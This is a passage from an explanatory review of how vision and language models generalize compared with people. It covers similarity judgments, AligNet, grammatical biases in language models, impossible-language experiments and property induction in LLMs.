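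The neural results overlap more. Both groups used some of the same recordings, and both found that beyond some point, better models no longer predict them better. They disagree about whether prediction then levels off or gets worse. One difference is that Gokce and Schrimpf fitted curves to models with different amounts of computation, while Linsley and colleagues followed the best models at each level of accuracy, including many trained on web-scale data. But Gokce and Schrimpf also found a plateau when they checked ready-made models, including some with web-scale training, so the range of models doesn't fully explain the disagreement. I think the evidence is stronger for a plateau than for a decline, because the controlled experiments also support a plateau.

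On another measure, larger models do seem less human-like. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, compared how far a distortion moves an image in a model's representation with how much people say it degrades the picture. Larger vision transformers matched people's judgments less closely. Raising the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total number of images shown stayed the same. Showing a model the same images more often made it less human-like. This measure concerns how noticeable a distortion is, so a model could do badly on it and still group objects as people do.

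### Which objects people consider alike

Similarity judgments are more closely related to how people generalize. People who learn that one animal has a certain disease are more likely to expect it in a similar animal than in a very different one. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) notes that similarity judgments capture this kind of generalization, as well as how people organize objects into broader and narrower groups.

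*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared models' choices with 1.46 million human answers to an odd-one-out task. People saw pictures of three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and chose the one least like the others. The researchers took the two pictures that a model represented most similarly and counted the third as its choice. Random guessing would match people's answers a third of the time. Even a perfect model could match only about 67% of them, because people disagree about harder cases such as a knife, a table and a candelabra.

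Model size and architecture had essentially no effect on agreement with people. Across all the models, agreement was almost unrelated to ImageNet accuracy (a correlation of 0.10). The training objective and the training data both made a substantial difference. Models trained on captioned images, or on larger and more varied sets of labelled images, agreed with people better than those trained only on ImageNet. Many of these models had been trained beforehand, so the results don't separate the effect of captions from that of more data, but some comparisons changed only the objective or only the architecture.

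A model's representation may also contain more human-like information than its raw similarities suggest. Muttenthaler and colleagues used some of the human answers to learn a linear transformation, which stretches some directions in the representation and shrinks others. This made models agree better with people on new objects and on two other sets of similarity judgments. The models had apparently learned many of the relevant features but weighted them differently than people do. Food and animal concepts were easy to recover, while sports equipment and objects associated with royalty were difficult.

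### Training on maps of useful features

If models give the wrong weight to features they have already learned, data about how people use those features might help more than additional photographs. Fel and colleagues trained networks on such data with a method they call harmonization. The networks learned to classify ImageNet photographs and were also penalized for any difference between their gradient maps and the ClickMe maps. Fel and colleagues compared the maps at several levels of blur, so a network could match the general region without matching every pixel of a rough human drawing.

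Harmonization raised a vision transformer's agreement with ClickMe maps from 28.7% to 72.6% on photographs it hadn't trained on, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. Because the training directly rewards agreement with the maps, a large gain is expected. The experiment with partly hidden pictures is more informative because harmonized networks used the visible parts more like people do, which Fel and colleagues hadn't trained them to do.

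Attention maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes as information passes through the transformer's layers, gave a different result. Their correlation with the ClickMe maps was 0.39 without harmonization and 0.38 with it. Fel and colleagues think harmonization changed how the transformer used information to reach a decision, rather than where it attended. The two kinds of map can't both fully show what the model relies on.

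Fel and colleagues didn't report accuracy on a standard OOD test. Linsley and colleagues later reported in a review that harmonized networks predicted the activity of monkey neurons better and had a more human-like sensitivity to adversarial changes. This is some evidence of broader effects, but it doesn't show how well harmonized networks handle unfamiliar images in general.

### Training on similarity judgments

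Human similarity judgments are hard to collect in large numbers. *Words are all you need?* (2022) calculates that comparing every pair in a set of 50,000 images would take about 1.25 billion judgments. Asking people to choose the odd one out of every group of three would take even more for a set of the same size, because 1,854 objects can already form over a billion such groups.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used a model to extend a limited set of human answers. The method, AligNet, has three steps:

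- They adjusted the representation of a large image model with a linear transformation so that it matched people's odd-one-out choices, including how uncertain people were. This model became the teacher.
- They used the teacher to sort ImageNet photographs into broad groups, took two photographs from one group and one from another, and had the teacher estimate how likely each was to be the odd one out.
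- They fine-tuned other models to reproduce those estimates, with a penalty for changing their parameters too much.

To test the result, they collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. Some groups of three had broadly different objects, some had objects from a single category, and some had two objects from one category and one from another. The table shows the range across the models they tested.

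| Kind of comparison | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different objects | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Objects within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models improved most on broadly different objects, where the worst model had started barely above chance. Most models had already learned from labels and captions where one category ends and another begins, but had learned much less about how the categories relate. The models could agree with people more often than people agreed with each other because the researchers compared the models with the majority's answer, which is easier to match than one person's answer, which may be unusual.

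The models' uncertainty also became more human-like. For broadly different objects, the correlation between their uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models before AligNet, but did far worse than the AligNet models. Its extensive training on images and text therefore hadn't supplied the same information as AligNet.

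AligNet also improved OOD accuracy. Every type of model improved on four tests in which the training and test images showed different subgroups of the same categories. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that these gains are comparable to those of methods designed specifically for robustness.

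The researchers also tested how well models learned categories from a single labelled picture of each. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons, and DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. A change in how one model represented lizards suggests why. Before AligNet, the model represented them as similar to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them closer to other animals, so a lizard became a better example for learning the category "animal".

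The one-picture tests come closer to the strongest sense of human-like generalization than most of the image benchmarks, because the model has to generalize from a new example. But they measured accuracy, and the researchers didn't give people the same examples to see whether they would include the same further pictures as the model. Part of the accuracy gain may come from the teacher model, which had learned from many captioned images before it learned from human judgments. The gain in agreement with people is easier to attribute to the human data. When an AligNet model and a version without the human alignment disagreed, every participant in a follow-up study sided with the AligNet model more often than with the other version.

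### What these judgments add to captions and labels

Unlike a category label, a ClickMe map provides some information about which parts of a photograph should count as evidence. But neither it nor a gradient map distinguishes a face's shape from its texture.

Training on labels also usually penalizes every wrong answer equally. Calling a cat a dog is penalized as much as calling it a teapot, provided the model gives "cat" the same probability in both cases. Captions contain more information about how things relate, but training a model to match pictures with captions mostly rewards it for telling apart the most likely matches. Muttenthaler and colleagues think this leaves the relations between very different things poorly organized. An odd-one-out judgment directly supplies such a relation, for example that a lizard and a fish belong together more than either does with a leaf.

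These judgments can therefore change how a model generalizes without adding new kinds of photographs. But they are a limited guide to human generalization, because people may judge similarity differently in different situations or cultures, and AligNet doesn't take context into account. For example, a blue glass jug is similar to other jugs when someone wants to pour water, but to blue glass bowls when someone is sorting recycling.

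Human data of this kind may help most when other training data is scarce. In *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026) analysed a simple linear model trained on both brain recordings and task examples. The recordings reduced the number of task examples needed by showing which input features to ignore, but the size of this reduction, as a share of the task examples, fell towards zero as the number of examples grew. It is an open question whether the same holds for similarity judgments and large nonlinear networks. AligNet improved models that had already been extensively pretrained, which suggests that human judgments can still be useful at that stage.

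## Whether text pretraining gives models human biases about grammar

The odd-one-out judgments behind AligNet show directly which things people consider alike. Ordinary text shows human biases less explicitly, but there is far more of it, and people follow the same grammatical rules whenever they write. Grammar is therefore a good test of whether a model can acquire human biases just by learning to predict text.

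### One set of sentences, two rules

English speakers turn "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" They might be moving the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "will", "can" or "does") to the front, or moving the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules produce the same question here, but they produce different questions when the subject contains a relative clause with its own auxiliary. Given "The dog that can swim will bark", the main-clause rule produces "Will the dog that can swim bark?" and the first-auxiliary rule produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

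People, including children, follow the main-clause rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions for which the rules give different results. He concluded that they must have an innate bias towards hierarchical rules, which depend on how phrases nest inside one another, over linear rules, which depend on word order. Other researchers think that children do hear such questions, or that a general preference for simplicity could lead them to the same rule.

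Researchers train a network on sentences that fit both rules, then test it on sentences where the rules lead to different answers. This resembles the test with the elephant-skinned cat, except that English speakers agree on the answer.

A network may follow the hierarchical rule because of its architecture or because of the text it learned from. Researchers can measure the effect of architecture by training different architectures from scratch on the same sentences, and the effect of text by comparing one architecture with and without pretraining. Neither comparison establishes that the network shares a general bias with people, since it could agree with them about how to form questions but disagree about another construction. Testing for a general shared bias requires giving people and networks the same ambiguous examples on a range of tasks.

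### Networks trained from scratch

*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) trained networks on a simplified English with 75 words. A network had to repeat a statement or turn it into a question, depending on a marker at the end of the input. In training, the networks only had to repeat statements like "the newts who don't fly do see my yak". The paper then tested the networks on turning such statements into questions.

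They tested nine designs, combining three kinds of recurrent network (a network that reads a sentence one word at a time) with either no mechanism for looking back at earlier words or one of two such mechanisms. They trained 100 copies of each design from different random starting values. Eight of the nine designs learned the training task. Two of these more often followed the main-clause rule, moving the right auxiliary in 78% and 64% of the test sentences, while the other six more often followed the first-auxiliary rule. Results also varied widely with the random starting values, and copies of a single design ranged from 17% to 90%.

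A second task showed that the two designs that succeeded on the question task didn't have a general, human-like bias toward hierarchical rules. The networks had to put sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("swims"), while a linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("swim"). All of these designs that learned the task overwhelmingly made the verb agree with the nearest noun.

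Only one model followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks, scoring 99% and 94%. Its computations followed each sentence's parse tree, which shows how the words group into phrases, and the researchers supplied the correct trees. This design biased the model toward the hierarchical rule without restricting it to that rule, since it learned the first-auxiliary rule perfectly when the training sentences supported it. Following the hierarchical rule on both tasks required both the tree-shaped computation and the correct trees. With uninformative trees, the model scored 5% and 7%, and an ordinary network that saw the correct phrases marked with brackets scored 35% and 0%.

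McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalization about syntax may require built-in syntactic structure, at least when learning from text alone. Newer evidence makes this less likely. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Ahuja and colleagues that reused the training data from an earlier version of this experiment. With a more realistic training objective, language models did learn the hierarchical rule, so the earlier failure came partly from the networks' training task rather than only from their architecture.

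Architecture can still affect how strongly a model favors hierarchical rules. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) tests transformers with a built-in stack, a form of memory that returns the most recently stored item first. This suits nested phrases, because the phrase that opened last has to close first. These transformers had a much stronger hierarchical bias than standard ones, especially on question formation, although the results varied between tasks.

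### Learning a feature and learning to prefer it

Pretraining can also give a network a bias it lacked at the start. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this with RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. They pretrained twelve models on between 1 million and 1 billion words each, and tested the public version, which had trained on about 30 billion.

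They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two groups. In one task, every training sentence in the first group had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the second group had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two features. The twenty tasks paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, such as a sentence's length or whether its words were capitalized like a title.

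The models learned to recognize most of the features long before they preferred the grammatical ones. When only one feature separated the groups, most models sorted the sentences almost perfectly, although those with less than 100 million words of pretraining did poorly on two of the grammatical features. But when a grammatical feature and a surface feature both separated the groups, all twelve newly trained models mostly relied on the surface feature. Only the public model preferred the grammatical features fairly consistently, and even it often used the surface feature.

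To measure how strong these preferences were, Warstadt and colleagues replaced up to 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of such sentences at which the grammatical rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partway with none |

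This is how a prior should behave, because a stronger initial preference needs less evidence. Developing that preference also took far more text than a person needs to learn a language. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text, because model size also varied and the public model had trained on news and web pages as well as the encyclopedia articles and books that the others used.

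It also doesn't show that the public model's preferences were human-like, because Warstadt and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people, who might use surface features too. For example, the models strongly preferred capitalization to grammar, but a person asked how "The Cat Chased a Mouse" differs from "The cat chased a mouse" would presumably also mention the capitals.

### Depth and child-directed speech

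Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, separated the effects of parameters and text more carefully. They used versions of T5, a transformer that takes one piece of text as input and outputs another. An earlier study had found that pretrained T5 models generalize hierarchically after fine-tuning, while networks without pretraining don't. Mueller and Linzen fine-tuned their models to form questions and to turn active sentences into passive ones, again with examples that fit both a hierarchical and a linear rule.

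Among models that had all trained on about 34 billion words of web text, larger ones were generally better at choosing the right auxiliary, but the relationship was loose (a rank correlation of 0.58). Depth mattered more than total size. For the same number of added parameters, adding layers raised accuracy about three to five times as much as making the layers wider. A model with only four layers in each half did worse on passives than a deeper, narrower model with fewer parameters.

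Mueller and Linzen suggest that each layer may combine smaller phrases into larger ones, so a deeper model can represent more nesting. On this evidence, adding parameters can strengthen a human-like preference even without new text, which Bayesian updating alone gives no reason to expect. However, the number of parameters poorly predicts whether the preference will strengthen.

To study the effect of the kind of text, the researchers kept the architecture fixed and pretrained new models on different sources, including transcribed speech to children. The table shows how often each model moved the correct auxiliary in the test questions.

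| Pretraining text | Words | Right auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 5 million | 73% |
| Wikipedia | 10 million | 46% |
| Wikipedia | 100 million | 27% |
| Wikipedia and speech to children | 105 million | 20% |
| Web text | 100 million | 67% |
| Web text and speech to children | 105 million | 60% |

Pretraining on five million words of speech to children worked better than pretraining on 100 million words from Wikipedia. Models needed a billion words from Wikipedia to get more than half the questions right, but about 100 million when the articles were in simplified English. Mueller and Linzen think simple language may help because the same words recur in many contexts, or because short sentences make their structure clearer.

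However, mixing in the speech to children didn't help. It made up less than 5% of the combined text, and its style may have been too different for the model to learn from both together. Mueller and Linzen propose training on simple speech first, then on other text once the model has a hierarchical bias.

People ask children a lot of questions, so the models might have learned about questions in particular from the transcripts, rather than about hierarchy. The passive task is some evidence against this, because models pretrained on speech to children also needed less text to learn the hierarchical rule there, but most models did well on passives anyway. Mueller and Linzen also pretrained each model only once, and repeating the fine-tuning five times doesn't show how much the results would vary between pretraining runs. The advantage of speech to children over Wikipedia is more convincing,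 because it appeared in models of every size and depth they tested.

### Training on artificial languages first

Some researchers first train models on artificial languages instead of simple speech, a method called pre-pretraining. Hu and colleagues studied it in 2025, and *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) also tests it, training a model on a formal language of properly paired brackets, like the good strings in the earlier bracket example, and then on natural language. The brackets are meant to give the model a weak expectation of nesting without teaching it any rule of English.

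*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) proposes pretraining a transformer entirely on sequences from randomly generated artificial languages. Because there are so many languages, the model can't memorize any one of them and has to learn how to pick up a new one from the start of a sequence. This resembles the meta-learning experiment in which McCoy and Griffiths gave a network a prior over formal languages.

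If learning to pair brackets makes a model prefer hierarchical rules in English, this human-like bias would come from a structure that the researchers chose because brackets and human language share it. The bias therefore doesn't have to come from anything people wrote.

### Languages that people are not supposed to learn

Question formation tests one human preference at a time. Researchers can also test for a general preference for human languages over "impossible" ones, invented languages that break patterns shared by all human languages. One such language might place a grammatical marker exactly three words after each verb, since no known human grammar counts words this way. Chomsky and others have argued that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well, so studying them reveals little about how people learn language.

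In 2024 Kallini and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on English and on altered versions of English. They compared the models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between when predicting the next one. Futrell and Mahowald, two of the researchers, report that every altered version was harder to learn than English. They attribute the difference to inductive biases that suit the structure of language but may also suit other kinds of data.

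In 2025, Yang and colleagues extended the approach to more languages and reached a similar conclusion. The same year, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues extended it to word orders that are unlikely rather than impossible in human languages.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia text in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what would be expected by chance.

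The results differed greatly between alterations. Swapping each pair of neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder for GPT-2 to learn, while reversing whole sentences made only two harder, as did swapping the first and third words. GPT-2 therefore had a fairly consistent preference for the original languages over those with neighbouring words swapped, even though it had no consistent preference overall. Many of the learning curves also nearly coincided, so some of the 54 comparisons depend on tiny differences.

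Ziv and colleagues also found that the human languages as a group were no easier than the impossible ones. Russian and Italian were harder than every altered version of the other seven languages. This is weaker evidence about human biases, because perplexity also depends on things like how many forms each word takes. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their way of dividing text into words may have put languages with many word forms at a disadvantage.

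Their method differed from Kallini and colleagues' in how it divided the text and in several training settings, which may explain the conflicting results. Ziv and colleagues reply that learning curves are a poor basis for a conclusion about human learning if the conclusion depends on such settings. That objection seems fair, but it applies equally to their own negative result.

### A preference for local structure

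One property seems to explain many of these results better than the division into possible and impossible languages. In most human languages, words that help predict each other tend to be close together, a pattern known as information locality. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, measured it with *m*-local entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol *y* for someone who sees only the previous *m* − 1 symbols, *c*:

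$$H_m = -\sum_{c} P(c) \sum_{y} P(y \mid c)\,\log P(y \mid c)$$

In a language with four equally likely sentences, AAAA, AABB, BBAA and BBBB, each letter after the first matches the previous one five times in six, so the previous letter helps predict the next. Swapping the two middle letters of each sentence gives AAAA, ABAB, BABA and BBBB. There are still four equally likely sentences, so the language as a whole is no less predictable. But each letter now matches the previous one only half the time, so the uncertainty about the next letter, given only the previous one, rises from 0.65 bits to 1 bit.

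Someya and colleagues reordered English sentences in ways that can also be undone, so the total uncertainty stayed the same while the local uncertainty changed. Both transformers and an older kind of recurrent network had more difficulty with the versions with higher local uncertainty. The same was true for randomly generated artificial languages, so the effect doesn't depend on English or on how they reordered it.

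A reliance on nearby words is also consistent with most of the results from Ziv and colleagues. Swapping neighbouring words disrupts local patterns throughout a sentence. Reversing a sentence keeps the same words next to each other, and swapping the first and third words affects only its beginning, so neither should make a language much harder for a network with this bias. Contrary to this prediction, GPT-2 had much more trouble with reversed sentences than with natural ones in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), but the experiment used only one training run per language.

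A preference for local structure would resemble a human one, at least in its effects. Researchers think that human languages keep related words close together because people have limited memory. A transformer can use every word in its input window, so its preference probably has a different cause. The preference also differs from a hierarchical bias and can work against it. A network that relies on nearby words is more likely to make a verb agree with the nearest noun, as the recurrent networks did in the tense task.

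In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tuned a transformer's mathematical functions on ordinary text, computer code and mathematics questions. Functions tuned on scrambled text worked very poorly, so here too the benefit depended on word order and not just on which words were common. Functions tuned on ordinary text usually helped with code, while those tuned on mathematics made models worse at language. But the researchers measured prediction rather than grammar, so the better designs may not be more human-like.

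### What happens in larger models

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a preference for human languages might get stronger or weaker with scale. In *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), Jia, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 with newer models of up to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on ordinary English and on altered versions of it, then calculated how much higher the model's perplexity was on the altered versions.

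| Change to the English text | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-numbered words separated from odd-numbered ones | 30% | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| Shuffled by a fixed rule | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Part of each sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| Marker placed four words late | 33% | 13% | 2% | 1% |
| Shuffled at random | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |

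Larger models had less trouble with the altered versions, except for the random shuffle. A random shuffle removes information that no learner can recover, so the gap on that version is weak evidence of bias. Jia and colleagues argue that larger models handle the other changes better because they rely less on grammatical form and more on meaning, which a reversible change preserves. If they are right, scale makes models less selective about which languages they can learn, and therefore less like people if people do have this bias.

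However, the comparison doesn't isolate scale, because GPT-2, Llama and Qwen differ in far more than size, and the larger models had already been pretrained on enormous amounts of ordinary text. Within the Qwen family, the gaps shrank by only about a quarter to a half with a 28-fold increase in parameters. Pretraining on English also makes this a different task from learning a first language. Once a model has learned how the words were rearranged, it can reuse almost everything it learned about English, much as an English speaker can learn to read sentences printed backwards.

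### Whether a model has to share every human bias

In a response to critics of their earlier work, Futrell and Mahowald argue that a model can help explain language learning even if it learns impossible languages well. They describe a network's biases as soft, meaning they make some languages easier to learn without ruling any out. Such biases may serve many purposes besides language. On this view, researchers should study which languages are easy or hard for models to learn, and use the results to learn about the biases that help with learning language, such as locality.

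Futrell and Mahowald's position is compatible with much of what Ziv and colleagues found. Ziv and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 doesn't share the innate biases that, on Chomsky's view, shape human languages, and Futrell and Mahowald don't claim that models share all human biases. But Ziv and colleagues hold that GPT-2's lack of these biases is no evidence against strong innate biases in people. Futrell and Mahowald think the success of language models shows that the biases needed to learn language can be softer and more general than many linguists had assumed, though they accept that some may be innate. Their case is weaker as an account of how children learn, because a bias that works only after billions of words of training text can't explain how a child learns from far fewer.

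Both sides cite a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues. Futrell and Mahowald emphasize that people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Ziv and colleagues cite it among studies that some linguists take as evidence that the brain processes possible and impossible languages in different regions. If learning speed is the test, a model that learns both equally well may resemble the people in that experiment more than the theory. But the participants already spoke another language, so the experiment doesn't show how well a child would learn an impossible language as a mother tongue.

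## How language models extend newly learned facts, words and habits

The adults who learned an invented version of Italian already spoke another language, and a pretrained language model has also learned a lot before it starts any new task. If training on human text makes a model learn the way people do, the model should extend a new fact, word or habit to the same cases as people do. The most direct test is to teach the model something new and see which other cases it extends it to. Researchers can put the new information in the prompt or train the model on it, which changes its parameters, and the two methods give very different results.

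### Extending a property from the prompt

Someone who learns that robins carry a certain enzyme will probably expect sparrows to carry it too, and will be less sure about penguins. Psychologists call extending a property from one thing to similar things property induction. They study it with unfamiliar properties so that people have to rely on how the animals are related.

In 1990 Osherson and colleagues proposed a formula for how strong such an inference seems to people:

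$$\text{strength} = \alpha \max_{p \in P} \text{sim}(p, c) + \frac{1-\alpha}{|C|} \sum_{i \in C} \max_{p \in P} \text{sim}(p, i)$$

Here *P* is the set of animals known to have the property, *c* is the animal in question, and *C* is the smallest natural category that contains all of these animals. The first term is the similarity between *c* and the closest known case. The second is coverage, which is how well the known cases represent the whole category. The weight α is between 0 and 1.

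The formula predicts that extra evidence can weaken a conclusion, an effect psychologists call non-monotonicity. Suppose α is 0.5, flies have the property, and the question is whether bees do. If the similarity of flies to bees is 0.7 and insects are on average 0.6 similar to flies, the strength is 0.65. If orangutans also have the property, flies are still the closest case to bees, but the smallest category containing all three is now animals. If each animal's similarity to the closer of flies and orangutans averages only 0.3, the strength falls to 0.5.

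Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, tested 11 such effects with 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 110 people judged which argument in a pair was stronger, with each person seeing only some of the pairs. GPT-3.5's judgments often depended on the order of the arguments. GPT-4's judgments matched people's on the effects of similarity, how typical the known cases were, and how broad the conclusion was.

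The clearest exception was non-monotonicity with a specific conclusion, as in the example of the bee. People judged the argument with the unrelated extra case weaker for birds and vehicles, and had no clear preference for mammals. GPT-4 judged the argument with the extra case stronger in all three domains, often explaining that more examples make a conclusion more certain. Han and colleagues suggest that people also consider why someone chose those examples. Someone who wanted to convey that bees have a property would be unlikely to mention an orangutan. GPT-4 generalized differently from people given the same evidence, though its reasoning was not necessarily worse.

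In a second experiment, 610 people rated single arguments. When the conclusion was about one kind of animal or vehicle, GPT-4 predicted their ratings almost as well as Osherson's formula did. But when the argument went from one mammal to all mammals, GPT-4's ratings were uncorrelated with people's. The older GPT-3.5 predicted people's ratings better on these broad conclusions. Han and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback made GPT-4 less likely to accept conclusions that go beyond established facts. If so, training on human ratings made GPT-4's generalization less human-like.

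GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-3.5 is older. The researchers also reported GPT-4's results for the best of several prompts, which favours it slightly. Newer and much smaller models also do well on some of these tests. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) repeated a 2002 experiment by Gelman and colleagues on how wording affects property induction. Four-year-olds and adults are most willing to extend a new property to a particular bear when they hear that "all bears" have it, less willing when they hear "bears", and least willing when they hear "some bears". Padmanabhan and colleagues first checked whether ten vision-language models could recognize the animals and understood "all" and "some". The two that clearly passed both checks showed the same order as people. The models' internal activity also grouped statements by how far they generalize, so "every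 bear" was close to "all bears" despite the different wording.

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the example of the blue glass jug in *Would you still call this Dax?*. They showed 30 people and five vision-language models a picture of an object with an invented name, then an altered version, and asked them to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) whether both could have that name. Some objects were familiar, some were hybrids such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and some resembled nothing that exists. The alterations came in up to 20 steps.

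People and models both gave the lowest ratings for keeping the name when the object gained or lost parts, and the next lowest when its shape changed. Changes of colour or texture mattered much less. Human and model ratings correlated at about 0.69 to 0.93. After one example, both would therefore extend the jug's name more readily to jugs of other colours than to glass bowls.

But the models extended names too widely. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models were still between 4 and 6. The models' high ratings could partly reflect a tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects, it still answered 6 in 30% of cases. As the changes accumulated, people also became much stricter about unfamiliar objects than familiar ones, and the difference reached two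 points by the last step. The models treated both about the same. People know what a chair can lose and still be a chair, but they don't know this about a new object, and that difference seems to matter less to the models.

In all these experiments, the new information was in the prompt, and the models had already learned most of the categories from human text. Training a model on a new fact is a separate test.

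### Invented categories in continued pretraining

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) taught models about eight invented entities with names such as "bisder" and "ruper". The entities form a three-level hierarchy of categories, with all eight at the top, two groups of four below, and four pairs at the bottom. The members of each category share two properties, so two entities in the same pair share six properties, two in the same group of four but different pairs share four, and two in different groups of four share two.

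The training text states only that an entity has a property, using 30 different sentence patterns. It never mentions the categories, so a model can discover the hierarchy only from which entities share properties. The researchers mixed these sentences into the continued pretraining of two model families, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion). For 5,000 training steps, every batch contained 28 sequences of ordinary text and four about the entities. The entity sequences made up about 2 to 4% of the text.

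One entity also had an extra property that the text never gave to its partner in the pair. Each of the six entities outside the pair had a different extra property. The researchers tested whether the model would extend the first entity's extra property to its partner more readily than it extended the six others. If *E* is the partner, *P* is the first entity's extra property and *C*₁ to *C*₆ are the other six, then

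$$\text{induction advantage} = \log p(P \mid E) - \frac{1}{6} \sum_{i=1}^{6} \log p(C_i \mid E)$$

averaged over 12 sentence patterns, ten of which the model had not seen in training. If the model gives *P* four times the probability it gives each of the others, the advantage is log 4, or about 1.4. An advantage of 0 means that being in the same pair makes no difference.

The models did extend the property more readily within the pair. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text, this advantage disappeared, so it must have come from the hierarchy. They could also reconstruct the hierarchy from the models' internal activity, perfectly for the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and almost perfectly for a small Pythia model. Training the models to predict the next word was enough to produce category-based generalization. But once the training text no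 longer included the sentences, the models lost both the facts and the generalization within a few hundred training steps.

### More pretraining against more parameters

To test the effect of pretraining, Sobotka and colleagues taught the same kind of hierarchy to versions of a model saved at different points, from an untrained network to a fully pretrained one. With a few exceptions, versions with more pretraining had a larger induction advantage. This is some of the best evidence that pretraining changes how a model learns from later parameter updates, as well as what it can do with a prompt. It doesn't establish that the effect depends on humans having written the text, because the researchers didn't compare human text with an artificial substitute, and training on artificial bracket languages can also prepare a network to learn hierarchical rules.

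Adding parameters, by contrast, reduced the advantage when models trained on the same sentences about the entities. Pythia's smallest model, with 70 million parameters, did better than its largest, and OLMo 2 did better with 1 billion parameters than with 7 billion.

Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorize each fact separately. A small model may be unable to store every pair of entity and property quickly enough, so it learns the categories, which is easier. A large model has less need for the categories. If so, larger models should memorize the facts faster and develop the induction advantage more slowly, and in the Pythia family they did both.

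This supports the hypothesis but doesn't show that faster memorization caused the weaker generalization. The researchers didn't vary how fast a given model memorized, and learning rates may have differed with model size because each model kept the rate from its original training. A stronger test would be to give a large model many more entities, so that learning the categories saved more effort, and check whether its advantage returned.

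The training text might also have given the larger models good reason not to generalize. It listed the extra properties in every batch and never listed one for the partner. After thousands of repetitions, a learner could reasonably conclude that the partner doesn't have the property. Someone who hears once about an enzyme in robins has no such evidence about sparrows. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a large model would fail to generalize from a fact that appeared only a few times in its training text.

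Still, the result counts against the idea that larger networks naturally prefer simpler explanations. It fits the Bayesian argument better, since added parameters bring no new evidence. It may not apply to scaling in practice, because developers usually increase data along with size, and the largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters. The study also had no human participants. It counted a generalization as correct if it followed the researchers' hierarchy, which is much smaller and tidier than the categories people use.

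### Learning what kind of feature defines a name

A child who has learned that cups have one shape and spoons another may also learn that objects with the same name usually have the same shape. Psychologists call this an overhypothesis, a generalization about how other generalizations work. It lets the child extend a new object's name to others of the same shape after seeing the object once. In a 2002 study by Smith and colleagues, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning names for categories defined by shape. They then extended the names of new objects by shape.

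Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, looked for the same step in small transformers with 3.4 million to 25.6 million parameters. The models were trained from scratch on artificial sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which the three invented adjectives stand for a shape, a colour and a texture. Every blicket has the same shape, but colours and textures vary. The models always chose the right shape for nouns from their training. For new nouns, they chose correctly between two shapes only 50 to 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

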